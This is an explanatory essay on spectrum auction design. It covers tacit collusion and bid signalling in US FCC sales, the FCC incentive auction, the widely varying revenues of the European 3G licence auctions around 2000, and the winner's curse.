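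In the early rounds of the 2006 sale, prices for the large regional licences rose together, at about the same amount per MHz-pop. Bidding was likely to stop first in the thinly populated interior, so SpectrumCo risked being left with those licences before it knew what the coasts would cost. In round 9 it doubled the price of the licences covering the Northeast and the West, from about $0.20 to $0.40 per MHz-pop. Wireless DBS had a few hours to decide whether to commit hundreds of millions of dollars more. It used a waiver and then left the auction without buying anything.

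SpectrumCo's other advantage was a forecast of the auction's final revenue, based on bidders' budgets. Bidders usually have a fixed budget, and if one licence becomes too expensive, many of them spend the money on another. The sum of all the bids in a round, including losing ones, is therefore a rough measure of how much they will eventually spend. If the standing high bids total $10 billion but all the bids together total $15 billion, the total price will probably rise by about another $5 billion. In 2006 the sum of all bids peaked at $14.2 billion in round 11, close to the final revenue. From round 15 on, the sum was within 10 percent of the final revenue, even though prices in round 15 were still 40 percent below their final level.

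By the end of round 12, high bids totalled just over $5 billion on the large regional licences, which covered 40 MHz, and $737 million on the smaller licences, which covered the other 50 MHz. If the total was going to stop near $14 billion and the large licences kept rising, there would not be enough money left to push the small ones to the same price. SpectrumCo switched to the small licences the next morning. It paid $0.45 per MHz-pop, while the four largest incumbent buyers paid an average of $0.68. At that average price, SpectrumCo's licences would have cost more than $3.5 billion instead of $2.4 billion.

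The incumbents could see the same bids, so in theory they should have switched too and closed the gap. The activity rule may be part of the reason they didn't. A company that wants to swap three small licences for one large one may not have enough eligibility unless rivals outbid it on all three at once. Bulow and colleagues also suspect that the incumbents, who did not face the same all-or-nothing decision, put less work into forecasting.

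If budgets set the average price, auction prices depend partly on how much money companies could raise that year, which makes them an imperfect measure of what spectrum is worth. Average prices in large and small FCC sales ranged from $0.18 per MHz-pop in September 2000 to $4.37 four months later. The frequencies were different, but operators can often build more masts instead of buying spectrum, and the cost of masts doesn't change that fast. The budget forecast can be wrong, however. In the 2008 sale, the sum of all bids peaked at $25.6 billion, but revenue was only $19.6 billion. Much of the gap came from Google, which had bid $4.7 billion to trigger a rule opening part of the spectrum to outside devices and stopped bidding once Verizon outbid it.

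Others believed that incumbents had shut newcomers out of the 2006 sale. Wireless DBS complained to the FCC that the rules put entrants at a disadvantage. The advocacy group Public Knowledge promoted the work of Gregory Rose, who had concluded from ten years of auctions that incumbents used signals to hold prices down and blocking bids to keep entrants out. He then examined more than 16,000 bids from the 2006 sale. Incumbents can use exposure to keep an entrant out by driving up the price of one licence it needs, which makes the rest of its set too risky. But the jump in prices that put Wireless DBS under pressure in round 9 came from the other entrant, which got its national network at a discount.

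### Signalling: bids as messages

The FCC originally published every bid, with the bidder's name, after each round. It expected this information to help companies judge what licences were worth, but companies could also use their bids to send messages to rivals.

The best evidence of bidders exploiting the rules comes from a sale held between August 1996 and January 1997. The FCC offered three licences in each of 493 markets, and bidders could choose their bids to the dollar. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes a contest between two phone companies, USWest and McLeod, for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. McLeod had held the high bid in Waterloo, Iowa, since round 24, at $287,000. In round 59 USWest, which had shown no recent interest in Waterloo, bid $313,378 there, an amount ending in Rochester's market number.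 McLeod had to bid $345,000 to regain the lead. When McLeod bid on Rochester again, USWest bid $62,378 for one of McLeod's licences in Marshalltown, Iowa. McLeod regained the lead there too but stopped bidding on Rochester, and USWest won that licence.

The last three digits cost USWest almost nothing, and the company apparently used them to tell McLeod why it was being punished. Cramton and Schwartz caution that they infer this from circumstantial evidence and make no claim about what any company intended.

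A computer search of 23,157 bids for similar cases found 559 candidates, and a check by hand reduced these to 37 episodes. A bid counted only if the company making it had just been outbid by a rival in another market, had shown no recent interest in the market where it was now bidding, and kept bidding on the licence it wanted. In 19 of the 37 episodes, the company sending the signal won the disputed licence within five rounds. Six of the 153 bidders regularly sent such signals, and together they won about 40 percent of the spectrum, measured by population.

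The effect on revenue is harder to establish. In the markets where a signal had worked, prices were only slightly lower than a statistical model predicted, a loss of $12 million to $18 million in a sale that raised over $2 billion. This estimate may understate the effect, because companies punish rivals mainly where competition is already fierce, and a credible threat may keep prices down in markets where nobody has to carry it out. Cramton and Schwartz therefore also compared what the six companies and other bidders paid. On the licences open to large firms, the six paid $3.06 per person and the others $4.41, after allowing for differences between markets. The gap was much smaller on the licences reserved for small firms, where competition was stronger.

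That comparison can't rule out that the six were simply better at finding bargains. A more specific clue is that companies seemed reluctant to bid against AT&T, which had a reputation for retaliating. Two licences in each market were practically identical, yet when AT&T held one and the other was 50 percent more expensive, companies still chose the expensive one 27 percent of the time. Fox and Bajari point out that fear of retaliation can also harm efficiency, since a company may leave a useful licence out of its group to avoid a bidding war over the licences it already has.

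The FCC first stopped companies from typing their own bid amounts. Under click-box bidding, a company chooses between one and nine increments from a menu, so it cannot use spare digits to send a code. The FCC also limited each bidder to withdrawing bids in at most two rounds. The 1996 to 1997 sale had 789 withdrawals, few of which were related to a failed attempt to assemble a group of licences.

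Click-box bidding stopped bidders from putting codes in their bids, but they still retaliated against rivals. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) gives an example from 2006. Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile in Hawaii, where T-Mobile had led for about 60 rounds. T-Mobile retook the lead in Hawaii and, in the same round, bid for the only time on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier was leading. Cavalier retook the lead in Columbia and never bid on Hawaii again.

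A company that doesn't know who outbid it can't easily retaliate, so the next step was to hide bidders' names until the auction was over. The FCC had planned to do this in 2006 if competition looked weak, which it defined as bidders' combined eligibility being less than three times what was for sale. The ratio was 3.04, so the names stayed public. In 2008 the FCC hid them. MetroPCS objected that small firms need to know who else is bidding to reassure their lenders.

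Under their strictest definition of retaliation, Bajari and Yeo found 38 episodes in the 2006 sale and 17 in the 2008 sale. The 2008 sale had more than twice as many bids, so the rate per bid fell by about four-fifths. They warn that the companies and the licences also differed, so the new rule may not explain the whole drop. Since companies in 2008 could at best guess whom they were bidding against, some of the 17 episodes were probably coincidences, and so some of the 38 probably were too.

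### Demand reduction: taking less to pay less

Companies can also keep prices low without sending any messages. Suppose the government is selling two identical licences in an ascending auction. Company A values each at 10 and company B values each at 8. If each company tries to win both licences, the price of each rises until B gives up at 8. A pays 16 for licences worth 20 to it, a gain of 4. If each company instead bids for only one licence from the start, they have nothing to compete for and the auction ends at a price near zero, so A gains nearly 10 and B nearly 8.

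| | Price of each licence | A earns | B earns | Government receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete for two licences | 8 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Each takes one licence | Near 0 | 10 | 8 | Near 0 |

A gives up the second licence, which it values more than B does, but is still better off by 6 because winning it would mean paying 8 for it and 8 more for the first. The government loses nearly all its revenue, and the licences produce 18 in value instead of 20. The two companies can reach this outcome without speaking to each other, as long as each sees that the other would also do better if it stopped bidding.

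This also weakens the argument from similar prices, because two companies that split the licences this way pay the same price too. In the same 1995 sale where prices matched in 42 of 48 markets, Cramton sees signs that the largest bidders dropped out of some markets at prices well below any plausible value of the licences. More direct evidence comes from the first paging auction in 1994. PageNet, the largest bidder, cut its demand from three large licences to two while the price was still well below what the third was worth to it, because it expected that continuing to bid for the third would drive up the price of all three.

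A later resale by the FCC was close to an experiment. A large bidder in the 1996 auction for small firms failed to make its down payment, so the FCC auctioned that bidder's licences again. NextWave, the biggest winner in the first auction, bought 60 percent of the spectrum on offer, although it had not originally been the second-highest bidder on any of those licences. In the second auction, its bids could no longer raise the price of the licences it had already won.

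A high reserve price makes demand reduction less attractive. In the example, if the government refuses to sell below 7, A earns 3 by splitting the licences but 4 by competing for both, so it competes. Any reserve above 6 has this effect. But the government has to know roughly what the licences are worth to set the reserve, and a reserve above 8 would leave B with no reason to bid.

Another remedy is the Vickrey auction, in which each winner pays the value that others lose because it won. A would still pay 16 for both licences. If it asked for only one, it would pay 8, because B would have paid that much for a second licence. Holding back would leave A with a profit of 2 instead of 4. The Vickrey auction works well for identical items, but it can produce strange prices when some bidders want packages. Bulow and colleagues give a case in which one company offers 10 for a pair of licences and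 two others offer 9 for one each. The two small bidders win and pay 1 each, so the government collects only 2, even though the first company offered 10.

### Clock auctions

In a clock auction, the auctioneer announces a price for a group of interchangeable licences, and each company says how many it wants at that price. The price rises as long as companies want more licences in total than are on offer. Companies don't choose the dollar amounts, so they can't hide codes in them, and they don't have to switch between nearly identical licences to find the cheapest. The consultancy NERA expected this to help small bidders in particular. It wrote in 2015, just after a conventional FCC sale had raised nearly $45 billion, that the old format had been "a nightmare" for them.

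A clock auction doesn't prevent demand reduction, though, and may make it easier. In the example, both companies begin by asking for two licences at a price of zero. If B cuts its demand to one, A can do the same, ending the auction immediately and earning 10, or hold out for two and earn 4. Cramton analyses a version in which neither company knows the other's value, but each can see how many licences the other is asking for. If neither can raise its demand after cutting it, the only reasonable outcome is that both immediately cut to one and pay nothing. A single round of sealed bids for the same licences can also produce that outcome, but it can instead lead both companies to bid their true values.

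### Buying spectrum back

By the 2010s there was little good spectrum left to hand out, and the FCC wanted to move some spectrum from television to mobile internet. It could not just let phone companies buy out individual stations, because mobile networks need a wide, continuous band and every station in that band could have held out for a very high price. Congress solved this in 2012 by guaranteeing each station a channel, but not necessarily its existing one. If a station refused to sell, the FCC could move it to another channel and buy out a different station to make room.

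The FCC did this in the incentive auction, which ran from March 2016 to April 2017 and combined two clock auctions. In the first, the reverse auction, it offered television stations falling prices to give up their channels. A station that refused a price kept its right to broadcast. Before each refusal, software checked whether the station could still fit into the remaining channels without causing interference. If it could not, its price stopped falling and it became a seller at that price.

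Suppose only one channel is left for two neighbouring stations. Station X would accept no less than $50 million to sell, and station Y no less than $30 million. The price starts at $100 million and falls. Just below $50 million, X refuses to sell and takes the channel. That leaves no channel for Y, so its price freezes and it receives about $50 million. Y had no reason to exaggerate its minimum, because X's refusal set the price.

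In the second part, mobile companies bid in a rising clock auction for the spectrum the stations had given up. If they did not offer enough to pay for it, the FCC lowered its target and ran both parts again. The FCC first tried to clear 126 MHz and ended with 84 MHz, or 14 television channels. Mobile companies paid $19.8 billion for 70 MHz, the stations received $10.05 billion, and the remaining 14 MHz became available for unlicensed use.

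Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design*, later simulated the reverse auction under different rules. The FCC had used custom software to check whether stations would fit, and the best off-the-shelf alternative could have raised the cost of buying stations out by more than 20 percent. In the simulations, starting with too high a target also raised the cost by 4 to 50 percent compared with going straight to the final target, depending on what stations were assumed to be worth.

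The simulations assume that station owners bid honestly. That is clearly the best strategy for the owner of one station in a simple version of the auction, but not for a company that owns several. If one company owned both X and Y, it could pull X out at $90 million and collect $90 million for Y. This is demand reduction by a seller, and hiding names would not prevent it because the owner doesn't need a rival's cooperation. Doraszelski and colleagues simulated such strategies in 2017 and concluded that the FCC could have limited the damage by restricting how stations with a common owner took part.

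## Why did similar 3G licences raise €650 a head in Britain and €20 in Switzerland?

Between March 2000 and September 2001, nine western European governments auctioned licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phone networks. They were selling much the same frequencies, and most analysts thought a licence was worth roughly the same per person across the region. But Britain raised €650 per head and Switzerland raised €20.

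Phone companies expected 3G to bring fast internet access to phones that had mostly carried calls and text messages. *The Third Generation (UMTS) Spectrum Auction in Germany* (Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter, 2001) puts the new transmission rates at up to 200 times the old ones. But 3G used higher frequencies, whose signals did not reach as far, so a network needed 4 to 16 times as many base stations to handle the same traffic. A licence was usually worth more to an incumbent than to an entrant, because an incumbent could build on its existing sites and sell to its existing customers.

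Most governments divided the spectrum into four or five licences in advance and let each company win only one. Germany and Austria instead sold 12 small blocks, which bidders could combine into four, five or six licences. The revenue figures in the table come from Klemperer's *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (2001).

| Country | Date | Licences offered | Incumbents | Bidders at the start | Euros per head |
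|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | March–April 2000 | 5 | 4 | 13 | 650 |
| Netherlands | July 2000 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 170 |
| Germany | July–August 2000 | 4 to 6 (6 sold) | 4 | 7 | 615 |
| Italy | October 2000 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 240 |
| Austria | November 2000 | 4 to 6 (6 sold) | 4 | 6 | 100 |
| Switzerland | December 2000 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 20 |
| Belgium | March 2001 | 4 (3 sold) | 3 | 3 | 45 |
| Greece | July 2001 | 4 (3 sold) | 3 | 3 | 45 |
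| Denmark | September 2001 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 95 |

Sources disagree on a few entries. ITU (2002) puts Italy at €211 per head, and some counts give Austria or Denmark three incumbents instead of four.

### Klemperer's explanation

Paul Klemperer argues that bad auction design caused much of the variation in revenue in 2000, and that a designer's two main jobs are to attract entrants and prevent collusion. He calls good design "really good undergraduate industrial organisation", meaning that ordinary questions about competition matter more than advanced auction theory. Klemperer had advised on the British sale, so his account of the nine auctions is partly a defence of his own work.

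Ascending auctions can make collusion easier because they give bidders time to signal and retaliate, as the American sales showed. They can also discourage weaker firms from entering, because a stronger firm can always top their bids. *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (Klemperer, 2000) illustrates this second problem with a takeover. In 1995 the drug company Glaxo offered £9 billion for its rival Wellcome and let it be known that it would almost certainly beat any other offer. Two other companies were apparently willing to pay more, but preparing a bid would have cost tens of millions, and neither bid.

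The problem is worse when much of a licence's value is common to all bidders. A weak firm bids cautiously because outbidding a strong one would give it reason to suspect that it had overestimated the market, and the strong firm can then bid more confidently. Before the FCC's 1995 sale of a Los Angeles licence, the local phone company, Pacific Telephone, hired a prominent auction theorist to explain this logic to its rivals in seminars. Pacific Telephone won the licence for $26 per head, while two licences in Chicago, which most commentators considered a less attractive market, sold for $31 per head.

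A weaker firm has a better chance of winning a sealed-bid auction than an ascending one. In the earlier hypothetical, an operator would pay up to €80 million for a regional licence and a cable company would pay up to €60 million. The cable company can expect to lose an ascending auction, so it may stay away and leave the operator to pay the €40 million reserve price. In a sealed-bid auction, the cable company may enter because the operator might bid too low, and this competition forces the operator to bid more. The disadvantage is that the licence sometimes goes to the firm that values it less.

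Many economists nevertheless favoured ascending auctions, because a theoretical result says they raise more money when bidders' private estimates are related. In *Using and Abusing Economic Theory* (2002), Klemperer argues that this effect is usually tiny. If bidders valued a licence at €700 per head, he says, the effect might explain why one auction raised €640 and another €650, but revenues ranged from €20 to €650.

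### The Anglo-Dutch auction

Klemperer's compromise was the Anglo-Dutch auction, which starts with ascending bids and ends with sealed ones. Britain planned to use it when engineers thought there was room for only four licences, as many as there were incumbents. The price would have risen until five bidders were left. Each would then have made a sealed bid at or above that price, and the top four would have won, all paying the fourth-highest bid. A short final stage would have settled who got which licence. The ascending stage would have removed the firms that valued a licence least and let the others learn from the bidding, and the sealed stage would have left all five unsure who would lose.

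Binmore and Klemperer tested the design in a laboratory with people playing the bidders. The first trials looked very inefficient. After the team doubled the part of the players' pay that depended on profit, the winners' combined valuations came within 2 or 3 percent of the maximum. This shows that roughly the right bidders won, but it doesn't show whether the design attracts more bidders. An experiment commissioned by one of the real bidders found that it did not necessarily attract more. Binmore and Klemperer reply that entry was fairly easy under either design in that experiment, unlike in the real sale.

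Britain switched from the planned Anglo-Dutch auction to an ordinary ascending auction because engineers found room for a fifth licence. With four incumbents each limited to one licence, at least one new entrant was now certain to win.

### Britain and the Netherlands

The British government reserved the largest licence for a new entrant, marketed the sale heavily, and paid its investment bank according to how many bidders took part. Two incumbents agreed to let an entrant's customers use their older networks, so that the entrant could offer national service while building its own network. Thirteen companies entered the auction. The press expected it to raise between £2 billion and £5 billion, but bidding lasted 150 rounds and reached £22.5 billion.

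Competition among the entrants raised the price of every licence, because a company outbid on one could switch to another. The licence reserved for an entrant was a partial exception. It was slightly larger than Vodafone's but sold for £4.4 billion, while Vodafone paid about £6 billion. Reserving it may have brought more bidders into the auction, but it also meant that the winner didn't have to bid against the richest ones for that licence.

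The Dutch government held the next sale in July, under similar rules but with five licences for five incumbents. Van Damme (2002), in *The Dutch UMTS-Auction*, roughly calculates how much this disadvantaged an entrant. He assumes that each customer would bring in €3,000 over the life of the licence, after discounting future income. An incumbent with a third of the market's 6 million customers would earn €6 billion and spend €1 billion on its network, so it could pay up to €5 billion for a licence. An entrant with a tenth of the market would earn €1.8 billion and spend about €1.3 billion, so it could pay only €0.5 billion.

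The government originally planned to sell four licences, which would have left at least one incumbent without any. KPN, the former state monopoly, lobbied for five. It had learned from taking part in preparations for the British auction that newcomers do badly when there are as many licences as incumbents. The incumbents also kept newcomers out of the formal consultation, at one point on the grounds that the meeting room was too crowded.

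Ten companies registered for the auction, including five potential entrants. Deutsche Telekom's mobile arm joined the smallest incumbent, Ben. Hutchison, a Hong Kong company, withdrew after announcing with KPN that the two might cooperate elsewhere. Another entrant dropped out early, and a fourth withdrew 20 minutes before bidding began. Only Versatel, a small fixed-line company, was left to compete with the five incumbents.

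On Friday 21 July, with bidding near its end, lawyers for Telfort, one of the incumbents, wrote to Versatel. They argued that Versatel could only be bidding because it expected others to outbid it, and wanted to raise their costs or win access to their networks. Telfort threatened to hold Versatel liable for the damage. Versatel asked the government to exclude Telfort, the government refused, and Versatel stopped bidding on Monday. The sale raised less than €3 billion, although the government had forecast almost €10 billion.

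Klemperer treats the letter as one symptom of a badly designed auction. Van Damme agrees that the government was naive but doubts that the letter was decisive, since Versatel made two more bids after receiving it. He thinks Versatel never expected to win. The day before the auction, it had publicly invited the incumbents to negotiate over access to their networks or a share in a licence, and bidding gave it some power over them. If he is right, the auction had no entrant that seriously hoped to win, which would support Klemperer's argument about entry even more than intimidation would.

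Van Damme also questions whether the Dutch auction failed. Its official goals were efficient use of spectrum and a competitive market, not high revenue or new entrants, and three of the five incumbents had won their licences only two years earlier. His objection to judging auctions only by revenue is fair, and Klemperer concedes that nobody can show that the high-revenue sales gave licences to better firms. But it doesn't explain why the Dutch price was so low.

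### Italy, Switzerland and the price of a low reserve

Having one more licence than incumbents did not guarantee revenue as high as Britain's. Italy also had five licences and four incumbents, but only six companies entered. To avoid a repeat of the Dutch sale, the government had said it could withdraw a licence if there weren't more serious bidders than licences, so every company had a reason to welcome a sixth bidder, however weak. The sixth, a joint venture called Blu, quit within two days, when the price was just above the reserve. Officials suspected that it had entered only to stop the government from withdrawing a licence, but an investigation found no evidence of this. Italy raised less than €14 billion, against an official estimate of more than €25 billion.

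Switzerland had four licences and three incumbents, and nine companies planned to bid. The government let companies agree at the last minute to bid jointly, and in the final week the number of bidders fell to four, one for each licence. The government postponed the sale and tried to change the rules, but the remaining bidders insisted that it was legally bound by the original ones. The auction took three hours. According to Swissinfo's *Bidders fork out "paltry" sums for Swiss UMTS licences* (2000), three winners paid the minimum of 50 million francs and the fourth, Orange, paid 55 million.

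Joint bidding is especially attractive in an ascending auction because when two strong firms combine, no other firm is likely to replace the lost competitor. In a sealed-bid auction, their agreement would improve weaker firms' chances of winning and might bring some of them back. Klemperer suggests that Deutsche Telekom or Hutchison, both of which left the Swiss auction in its final week, might have returned under sealed bids, though this is speculation. Britain also had a simpler protection because it kept the right to cancel its sale if too few bidders came.

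A higher reserve price would have limited the loss of revenue under any auction format. By December the Swiss government knew what licences had sold for in Britain and Germany, yet it set its reserve at about a thirtieth of those prices per head. A reserve of €200 per head would have brought in about €1.4 billion instead of €136 million if the same four companies had accepted it. The Dutch government believed that the law prevented it from setting a binding reserve, so it promised to lower the opening price on any licence that attracted no bids. All but one of the bidders then made no bids in the first rounds, and the opening price fell to zero on four of the five licences.

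Reserve prices can also be too high. Binmore and Klemperer describe a Turkish sale of two licences, one after the other, in which the price of the first became the reserve for the second. One company bid so much for the first that no rival was willing to match it for the second. The second licence went unsold, so the company avoided a competitor.

### Germany and Austria: the same rules, two results

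In Germany each bidder could buy two or three of the 12 blocks, so at least one of the seven bidders had to lose. Debitel left first, when the price had reached about €2.5 billion per block. MobilCom, another entrant, had already told a newspaper that if Debitel failed to win, Debitel could offer services on MobilCom's network and save the cost of a licence. This sounded like an invitation to quit, but the government did nothing. Excluding MobilCom could have ended the auction at about 3 percent of its final price.

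Once Debitel left, the other six companies could have stopped bidding and taken two blocks each. But the two largest incumbents, Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone-owned Mannesmann, kept bidding for a third block, which would have forced a smaller company out. None of the smaller companies gave way. Deutsche Telekom and then Mannesmann settled for two blocks, and the auction ended at about €4.2 billion per block. *The German UMTS Design* (Ewerhart and Moldovanu, 2002) calculates that the six companies paid about €20 billion more for the same division of the spectrum than if they had stopped when Debitel left.

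Grimm and colleagues, who had advised one of the bidders, defend both the German auction's design and the companies' behaviour. Two entrants won licences, though critics had predicted that the four incumbents would take everything. Germany licensed six networks and raised very high revenue. In their model, the two big incumbents don't know how much the weakest remaining bidder is willing to pay. They raise the price to find out, because a third block and one less competitor would be worth a lot to them. When the weakest bidder turns out to be willing to pay a lot, they give up on the third block.

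Klemperer finds this unconvincing because of when Deutsche Telekom gave up. The price was approaching the level at which the weaker companies had left the British auction, so each further increase was more likely to drive one out, and Deutsche Telekom had more reason to continue than before. Some observers wondered whether its majority owner, the German government, had influenced its objectives. The model shows that the behaviour could have been rational, but it depends on assumptions about valuations that nobody outside the companies can check. Either way, Germany's high revenue depended heavily on a costly gamble by two companies.

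Austria used the same rules in November, but only six companies entered, so each could have two blocks. A week before the sale, Telekom Austria said publicly that it would be satisfied with two blocks if the others behaved similarly, but would bid for a third if a rival did. Limiting demand in this way suited all six, and the auction ended in under two days (RCR Wireless, *UMTS license update*), at about €100 per head. The government had set the reserve price at an eighth of the German price.

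Under the German rules, each of the four bidders in Switzerland could have taken three of the 12 blocks, and none would have needed to outbid another. Those rules could have helped only if the prospect of six licences had kept more companies in the auction. This makes it hard to agree with *The Swiss UMTS Spectrum Auction Flop* (Wolfstetter, 2001), which argues that Switzerland should have borrowed key parts of the German design.

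### Was it just the market?

An alternative explanation is that investors lost faith in telecoms between the British and Swiss auctions, when an index of European telecom shares fell by more than a third. If licence prices had fallen in proportion, Switzerland would still have raised roughly €400 per head. But share prices may understate the fall in licence values, because a licence is worth the revenue a company expects minus the cost of its network. If a company expects revenue of €10 billion and costs of €8 billion, a 10 percent fall in expected revenue halves the licence's value.

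The Dutch auction ended on 24 July 2000 and the German one began a week later, yet Germany raised more than three times as much per head. A gradual loss of confidence can't explain a low price followed almost immediately by a high one. Germany's larger and more central market may have been worth somewhat more, but analysts did not expect nearly so large a gap.

For Switzerland, Klemperer relies on forecasts and share prices. After the British sale, analysts predicted that the Swiss auction would raise as much as €1,000 per head, but in the week before it was due to start they predicted €400 to €600. Five days before the planned start, the Swiss regulator predicted about €400. When the number of bidders then fell from five to four, shares in Swisscom, the largest incumbent, jumped. After allowing for general market movements, Roland Meeks estimated that investors now expected the auction to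 raise €570 less per head. The margin of error was €320 either way, so they must previously have expected at least €250. The shares rose again when the government gave up trying to change the rules, though that rise was too small to be conclusive by itself.

In January 2001, weeks after the Swiss sale, the two applicants in France's beauty contest agreed to the original fee, which would have brought in €330 per head if all four licences had sold. Whether or not their valuations were sensible, companies were still prepared to commit far more than the Swiss price, so Switzerland could have charged much more than it did.

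Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) argue instead, in *The European UMTS/IMT-2000 license auctions*, that the value of a licence depends mainly on how many competitors the winner will face. Like Klemperer, they want governments to encourage entry, but their main reason is that consumers have no say in the auction. Their theory helps explain why Deutsche Telekom and Mannesmann fought so hard to reduce the number of winners from six to five, but it doesn't explain the differences between countries nearly as well. Ewerhart and Moldovanu cite an investment bank that valued a German licence at €14.75 billion with six operators and €17.6 billion with four. That is a difference of about 19 percent, whereas Britain raised more than 30 times as much per head as Switzerland.

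The market explanation is much stronger for the 2001 auctions. Analysts by then expected licences to raise about €50 per head. Belgium and Greece set reserve prices close to that and attracted only their incumbents. Each left a fourth licence unsold, but this is poor evidence that the auction format kept entrants away. The Greek government had promised easier payment terms if a fourth bidder appeared and sealed bids if there were five.

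### What the first auction taught the bidders

Britain benefited from going first, as its advisers had planned. Before March 2000, nobody knew which entrants were strong, so many thought they had a chance. The British bidding showed how much each company was willing to pay. Companies that had been clearly outbid saw little point in spending money on later auctions, none of which had more than seven bidders.

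The losers also learned that they could do better by joining forces. Sonera of Finland and Telefónica of Spain formed a joint venture after both lost in Britain. Other companies could wait and buy part of a licence from a winner later. They had a further reason not to bid in the auction, because their bids would reveal how much they were willing to pay when they negotiated with the winner.

Companies also find it easier to agree not to compete when they know each other's valuations. Klemperer gives an example of two firms that want one licence, each valuing it somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Their expected combined profit is 1/3 if they bid against each other and 1/2 if they agree to share the licence equally at a price of zero. But a firm that values the licence at 1 expects a profit of 1/2 either way, because its rival would on average drop out at 1/2 if they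 competed. Offering to share might also suggest that its valuation is low.

Now suppose that earlier auctions have shown that both firms value the licence at between 0.8 and 1. The firm that values it at 1 expects its rival to stay in until about 0.9, so it would earn only 0.1 by competing. Sharing is still worth 0.5, so even the strongest firm now wants a deal.

Early winners had another advantage, because a licence in one country made a licence next door more useful as part of a larger network. This strengthened already strong companies and gave the losers another reason to stay out of later auctions. Governments, meanwhile, became less careful, and several copied the British format in a hurry without safeguards such as the right to cancel the auction.

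### Denmark

Denmark sold its licences last, after telecom shares had fallen to less than a third of their level during the British auction. Just before the sale, Sonera gave a licence back to the Norwegian government for nothing. Denmark also had as many licences as incumbents, four of each, and an equal match had hurt the Dutch auction. But the Danish designers had read Klemperer's paper and chose sealed bids, with the four highest bidders winning and all paying the fourth-highest bid. The government also promised to keep the number of bidders secret, so the incumbents could not safely bid the minimum even if no entrant came.

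In Denmark's sealed-bid auction, a new entrant, HI3G, beat an incumbent to a licence. The sale raised €95 per head, almost double what most analysts expected. The sealed bids may not be the only reason. HI3G had already won a licence in neighbouring Sweden, which probably made a Danish one more valuable to it.

Hong Kong planned to sell four licences at almost the same time as Denmark, originally with a similar design. Its strong incumbents successfully lobbied for an ordinary ascending auction instead, and only four companies entered, although Hong Kong was thought to be an attractive market.

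## Did the winning bidders overpay?

By the end of 2002, companies had written off or handed back some of the 3G licences they had won. Saying that they overpaid can mean several things. A company may have won because it was more optimistic than its rivals. All the companies and their investors may have shared the same mistaken optimism. Or the price may have been a reasonable bet on a new technology that then did badly. A government might use a different method of sale to protect companies from being misled by their own high estimates, but no method protects them from a mistake that everyone is making.

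### The winner's curse

Suppose a licence is worth 100 to every bidder, but nobody knows this. Each company makes an estimate, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 70 and 130. The estimates are right on average. But if each company bids its estimate in a sealed-bid auction, the company with the highest estimate wins and usually pays more than the licence is worth. Economists call this the winner's curse.

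The mistake grows with the number of bidders. On average, n estimates divide the range of 60 into n + 1 equal gaps, and the highest estimate lies one gap below 130, at 130 − 60/(n + 1). That is 110 with two bidders and about 126 with thirteen, the number in Britain.

A careful company considers what the licence is likely to be worth if it wins. With thirteen bidders, the winner's estimate is about 26 too high on average, so the company should subtract 26 from its estimate to break even, and a little more to make a profit. With two bidders, it should subtract only 10 to break even. A careful company therefore bids less when it has more rivals, although most people's instinct is to bid more.

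An open auction makes the correction easier. Suppose the first company drops out at 74, and the others infer that 74 was its estimate. No estimate is more than 30 away from the true value, so the licence can't be worth more than 104. A company whose estimate is 126 also knows that the licence is worth at least 96. Its best guess is now 100, halfway between 96 and 104.

Selling several licences also weakens the winner's curse. Suppose thirteen naive bidders compete for five licences in an ascending auction, and each stays in until the price reaches its estimate. Bidding ends when the company with the sixth-highest estimate leaves, at about 104 on average. The five winners pay that price, although their estimates average 117.

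This result assumes that the bidders are alike. If four of them are incumbents who are certain to win, the other nine are competing for the one remaining licence, and the second-highest estimate among those nine sets the price.

| Naive bidders | Licences | Estimate that sets the price | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, sealed bids | 1 | Highest of 2 | 110 |
| 13, sealed bids | 1 | Highest of 13 | 126 |
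| 13, ascending | 1 | Second-highest of 13 | 121 |
| 13, ascending | 5 | Sixth-highest of 13 | 104 |
| 4 certain winners and 9 others, ascending | 5 | Second-highest of the 9 | 118 |
| 7, ascending | 6 | Lowest of 7 | 78 |

The last row resembles Germany, where six of the seven bidders won. They didn't get the bargain this arithmetic implies, because two incumbents kept bidding for extra spectrum after the seventh company had left. *A Stylized Model of the German UMTS Auction* shows that rational bidders in such a sale can later regret paying far more than necessary. That could happen even if every company knew exactly what 3G was worth.

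None of these corrections helps if the estimates are wrong on average. Suppose the licence is still worth 100, but everyone has read the same overoptimistic forecasts, so the estimates fall between 120 and 180. A careful company makes its deduction, watches its rivals closely, and still concludes that the licence is worth about 150.

### Oil leases and laboratories

The idea comes from the oil industry. In 1971 three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, used it to explain why companies had earned poor returns on drilling rights they bought at auction. Each company estimated from surveys how much oil lay under a tract, and the one with the highest estimate tended to win.

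*3rd generation (3G) mobile telecommunication services* (Mackley, 2009) reviews the later evidence, which is mixed. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen calculated that buyers lost an average of $192,000 per lease and that 62 percent of the leases were dry. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau discounted future income at 5 percent a year instead of 12.5 percent and found that buyers made money on average. Even so, 12 of the 18 firms they studied had bid more than was in their own interest.

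Overpayment is easier to measure in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows what the item is worth. When Kagel and Levin had students bid for items of uncertain value in 1986, small groups made a profit, though less than careful bidders would have made. Larger groups lost money because they didn't allow enough for the number of rivals. Practice doesn't seem to help much. In a 1991 experiment by Ball, Bazerman and Carroll, only five of 69 students learned to stop overvaluing assets after repeated attempts. Phone companies had far more at stake than students and could hire advisers, but none had bid for a 3G licence before the British sale.

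### What the British bidders thought they were buying

Almost everyone underestimated the British price. According to the National Audit Office's *The Auction of Radio Spectrum for the Third Generation of Mobile Telephones* (2001), the government's advisers predicted in April 1999 that the auction would raise about £1.5 billion. In January 2000, after thirteen companies had applied, they estimated £1 billion to £3 billion. The highest outside forecast the auditors found, published just after bidding began, was £6 billion. The companies had sought up to £2 billion in finance per licence, and five of the nine entrants withdrew at about that price.

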